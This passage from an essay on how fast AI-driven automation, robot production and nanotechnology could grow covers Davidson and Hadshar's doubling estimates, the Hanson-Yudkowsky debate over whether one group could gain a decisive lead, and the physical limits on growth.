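| AI directs human workers | Output rises about tenfold, once | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
| Robots run factories and build more robots | Doubles in about a year at first | Output of US factories, and the time a robot needs to earn its cost |
| Nanotechnology | Could eventually double in days or weeks | How fast small animals multiply |

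The tenfold gain in the first stage combines three rough guesses: that AI coaching makes manual workers twice as productive, that better-run organisations triple output, and that office workers who switch to manual jobs double the manual workforce. This seems optimistic because it leaves out equipment and materials, such as the extra excavators a mine would need for twice as many workers.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar start with US manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. Based on these figures, the stock of factories would double in about two years if factories produced only more factories. They then assume that AI would run the factories better, which lowers the estimate to about one year.

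Their other method treats a humanoid robot as an investment. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would also need new factories, and building those in a hurry is expensive. Allowing for this, and for savings on human labour, the method again gives about a year.

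The manufacturing figures leave out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, which would also have to double. The estimate from input-output tables described earlier includes them and still comes to about a year, so the omission may not matter much. Both estimates assume that machines can replace people throughout the economy. Davidson and Hadshar present theirs as a rough research note, and an appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" instead of one.

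Growth would accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar use past falls in the cost of other products to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first of these took a year, the second would take about nine and a half months and the third about seven and a half. After about 4.4 years, there would be about 1,700 times as many robots, and their number would take a month to double. Reaching that speed would take about two years if the growth rate doubled each time the number of robots did, and about seven years if it doubled after every five doublings. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, all of these times would triple, including the one-month doubling time.

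Very capable AI might learn more from each robot than human engineers do. If it learned ten times as much, costs would fall to any given level after a tenth as many robots had been built. This would bring the fast period forward, but it wouldn't make the rest of the curve steeper.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the highest possible speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that small, complicated machines can copy themselves quickly. But flies eat sugars, proteins and vitamins that other organisms have already made, so they are weaker evidence of how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

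They also extend the cost curves until 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powers 100 trillion robots, about a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have built so far. Their middle estimate gives a doubling time of a few hours, and their most aggressive one gives less than a second. No factory could double in less than a second, so the curves are clearly unreliable this far beyond the data.

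Production of some robots is already growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that makers produced 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Robotic arms are a more mature product, and their output of 570,000 was doubling only every eight years. In the most comparable past cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, a surge in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before.

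Those figures assume that people run the factories, so full automation could bring faster growth. But makers of a new product can take workers, parts and buildings from much larger industries. Once robots make up most of the economy, everything they depend on has to double too, so today's growth in humanoid robots is weak evidence about the later stages.

### What would a week's lead be worth?

The change could also seem sudden if one group got far ahead of everyone else. If the amount of machinery doubles every year, a group with a week's lead has about 1 percent more than its nearest rival. The same lead gives it about 17 percent more if machinery doubles every month, and 128 times as much if it doubles every day.

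In "Total Nano Domination", an essay from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky asks whether nanotechnology would spread gradually across many countries, as computing did, or give one group a decisive advantage. The debate was republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky thought a gradual spread was possible because machines can copy themselves to different degrees. Suppose 25 countries are competing and share some of their results. By the time one country has machines that copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, others have machines that do it from prepared chemicals, and others still use assembly lines, so no country suddenly becomes the only one with self-replication.

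The need for designs would also limit the leader. A country that could make any object would still have to design the weapons, power plants or anything else it wanted, and get the designs to work. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers execute every instruction exactly, yet the software industry still needs millions of programmers.

But a group with a nanofactory would avoid much of the dependence on suppliers that limited Engelbart's team. It could apply every improvement to its own supplies, so it could compound its gains without relying on the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky gave the example of somebody in 1950 who receives a modern computer. They could not use it to take over the world, because they would lack the chip factories to make more computers, but they might be able to if they had a nanofactory and a library of finished designs.

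The danger grows if machines can do the designing too. Yudkowsky imagined a world that already has nanofactories, where one team makes the first brain emulations capable of research a day before its rivals. On molecular computers, the emulations might think 10,000 times faster than people, so an hour would give them more than a year of work. If they used that hour to become ten times faster, the next hour would give them more than ten years.

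If emulations arrived before molecular computers, they would start out slow and a day's lead would hardly matter. The order in which the technologies arrive could therefore determine how sudden the change is. Yudkowsky thought somebody would use molecular computers to build AI by brute force before anyone created emulations.

### Hanson's case for a gradual change

Hanson accepted much of the physics but doubted the economics. In "Whither Manufacturing?", he warned against assuming that nanotechnology would put a machine that makes anything in every home. People in the 1970s expected everyone to share a few giant computers, so personal computers surprised them. He thought futurists had since overlearned that lesson, because no general law makes production more local.

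Big plants often have lower costs per unit of output. In bulk processing, a plant's output grows roughly with its volume, but the cost of its machinery grows roughly with its surface area. Machinery for a plant with eight times the volume costs about four times as much, or about half as much per unit of output. Small local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, but these advantages may not make up the difference.

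According to Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, general-purpose factories face a similar problem. They are easier to switch to a new product, but specialised ones can use less time, energy and material. Suppose a specialised factory costs $1 million to set up and makes shirts for $2 each, while a general one costs $10,000 to set up and makes the same shirts for $5 each. The general factory is cheaper only for runs of fewer than 330,000 shirts.

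A nanofactory would need many of its own parts in far larger numbers than that. Drexler's 1992 design already allows for this, with mills that repeat one operation in the early stages and manipulators that can follow different instructions in the later ones. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to expect specialised machines, but one nanofactory could contain them all. The argument counts against independent groups only if efficient production needs more kinds of machine than one group can afford to own.

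In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) had already argued that futurists underestimate how much people gain from a worldwide division of labour. An isolated group may become more capable, but groups that trade will too, and will probably stay ahead. He also noted that a factory with no workers would have to manage its own quality control, waste and errors, which would require much better AI than anyone had at the time.

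Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that automation would increase gradually. Yudkowsky expected it to resemble the history of DNA sequencing, with operators running larger and larger systems until some systems needed no operators. Hanson replied that even full automation wouldn't make production local, because different groups could automate different steps and ship parts to one another.

Hanson allows for a sudden change in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, where he says that self-copying factories could give the first company or army to build them a large and destabilising advantage. The advantage would be smaller if other manufacturing had already become cheap, for example if ordinary robots had cut costs tenfold. Design-ahead would make it larger, because the first owner could immediately start making products that had already been designed.

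Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, written 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, accepts that the laws of physics allow vastly better manufacturing. But Hanson found no argument there for a sudden arrival, only the observation that finished nanofactories would work quickly. Jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, but that didn't let the first industrial nation take over the world. Hanson guessed that people had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology, with one to three centuries left. If that progress took those 27 years, a constant pace would imply 63 to 243 more.

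A reader replied that Hanson's estimate might be right if people did all the work, but that machine intelligence could speed the work up. The objection is reasonable because the estimate extrapolates from a past pace that automated research is supposed to change. But enthusiasts have a poor record too. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder (2005) wrote that general-purpose molecular manufacturing would "almost certainly" be a reality by 2020.

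### What does the evidence say about their disagreement?

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about whether a group could make what it needs more cheaply than it could trade for it. In 2008 Yudkowsky observed that computers did hard calculations on their own general-purpose processors rather than sending the work to specialised machines elsewhere. Since then much AI work has moved to specialised chips in distant data centres, as Hanson's argument would suggest. Even OpenAI, which designed its own chip, relied on Broadcom's help. Living cells are better evidence for Yudkowsky, because they make most of their own parts in a very small space. Nobody knows whether a nanofactory would be more like a cell or like AI computing.

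They also disagree about where improvements come from. Hanson thinks most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances by different people, and that even big ideas need many small ones to be useful. The histories of machine tools and computer chips support this, as do the links between patents in different fields. In another essay in the debate, Hanson called groups of tools that improve one another "storms". Most die out quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that greatly changed the growth of the world economy.

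Automated research could weaken this argument without refuting it. A company with a million AI researchers might make thousands of small advances by itself, without needing one brilliant insight. Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that a company's AI can noticeably speed up that company's progress. But the company still depends on chips and software from many others, and competitors have stayed close behind. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day.

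Close competition is reassuring only if a short lead gives little advantage. A ten-day lead hardly matters when a rival needs a year to build a new factory, but it would matter enormously in Yudkowsky's scenario, where machines think 10,000 times faster and can build new computers within hours. Today's small gaps between companies support Hanson's view of the present, but they can't show whether the same gaps would stay harmless.

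Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to spread gradually mainly because he thought design would remain hard. This reason is weaker than it was in 2008, because AI now writes and debugs much of the code at leading companies. It still has some force, because code can often be tested in seconds, while a molecular machine may need physical experiments. If somebody found a reliable automatic check for molecular machinery, the design delay could shrink very quickly.

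Yudkowsky also argued that a self-improving AI should either run out of improvements or improve explosively, because growth in between would require an unlikely balance. The earlier calculations suggest that in-between growth is possible under a wider range of conditions. With a loop strength of 1.05, the illustrative model took 32 years to reach its singularity, and with 1.2 it took nine. Growth would accelerate in both cases, but people would have years to notice. Hanson's gradual change therefore doesn't require exactly balanced feedback.

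On the evidence so far, one small group seems much less likely to take a sudden lead than many groups are to grow rapidly. That judgement would change if one group had both a nanofactory that needed almost no outside supplies and AI that could design for it. Either alone would be less dangerous, because the group would have to wait for designs or equipment.

### Where would rapid progress stop?

In the scenario in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), automated engineers soon bring many fields to the limits of physical law, where progress stops. The book's imagined rocket engine, for example, weighs over 90 percent less than a metal one. Engineers couldn't repeat that gain many times, because an engine still needs some material to withstand heat and pressure.

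The most optimistic estimate given earlier for the limit of computing was 32 million times as many operations per joule as the best chips of 2026, or about 25 doublings. At one doubling every two years, computers would reach that limit in about 50 years. At one a month, they would reach it in about two years, and people would have far less time to adapt.

The Earth's energy supply allows fewer doublings. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet is about 10,000 terawatts, or 500 times as much. Total energy use could double only about nine times before reaching that level. The number of robots could double more times than that, because it starts small and robots could use energy that now goes to other things.

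Hanson also accepts that there are physical limits, but he says in his critique that they are compatible with technology growing at today's rate for a few more centuries, or much more slowly for millennia. Drexler's limits therefore restrict how large the change could be, but they don't show how soon it would happen. Progress might also slow well before it reaches the limits if the last improvements were the hardest to find.

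Not everything would plateau. Mathematicians could keep proving theorems, and designers could keep finding new uses for the same materials. People or machines could also expand into space, where there is far more energy and matter, but distance would eventually slow their growth. The volume that travellers can reach at a constant speed grows with the cube of time, so each doubling of that volume takes about 26 percent longer than the last.
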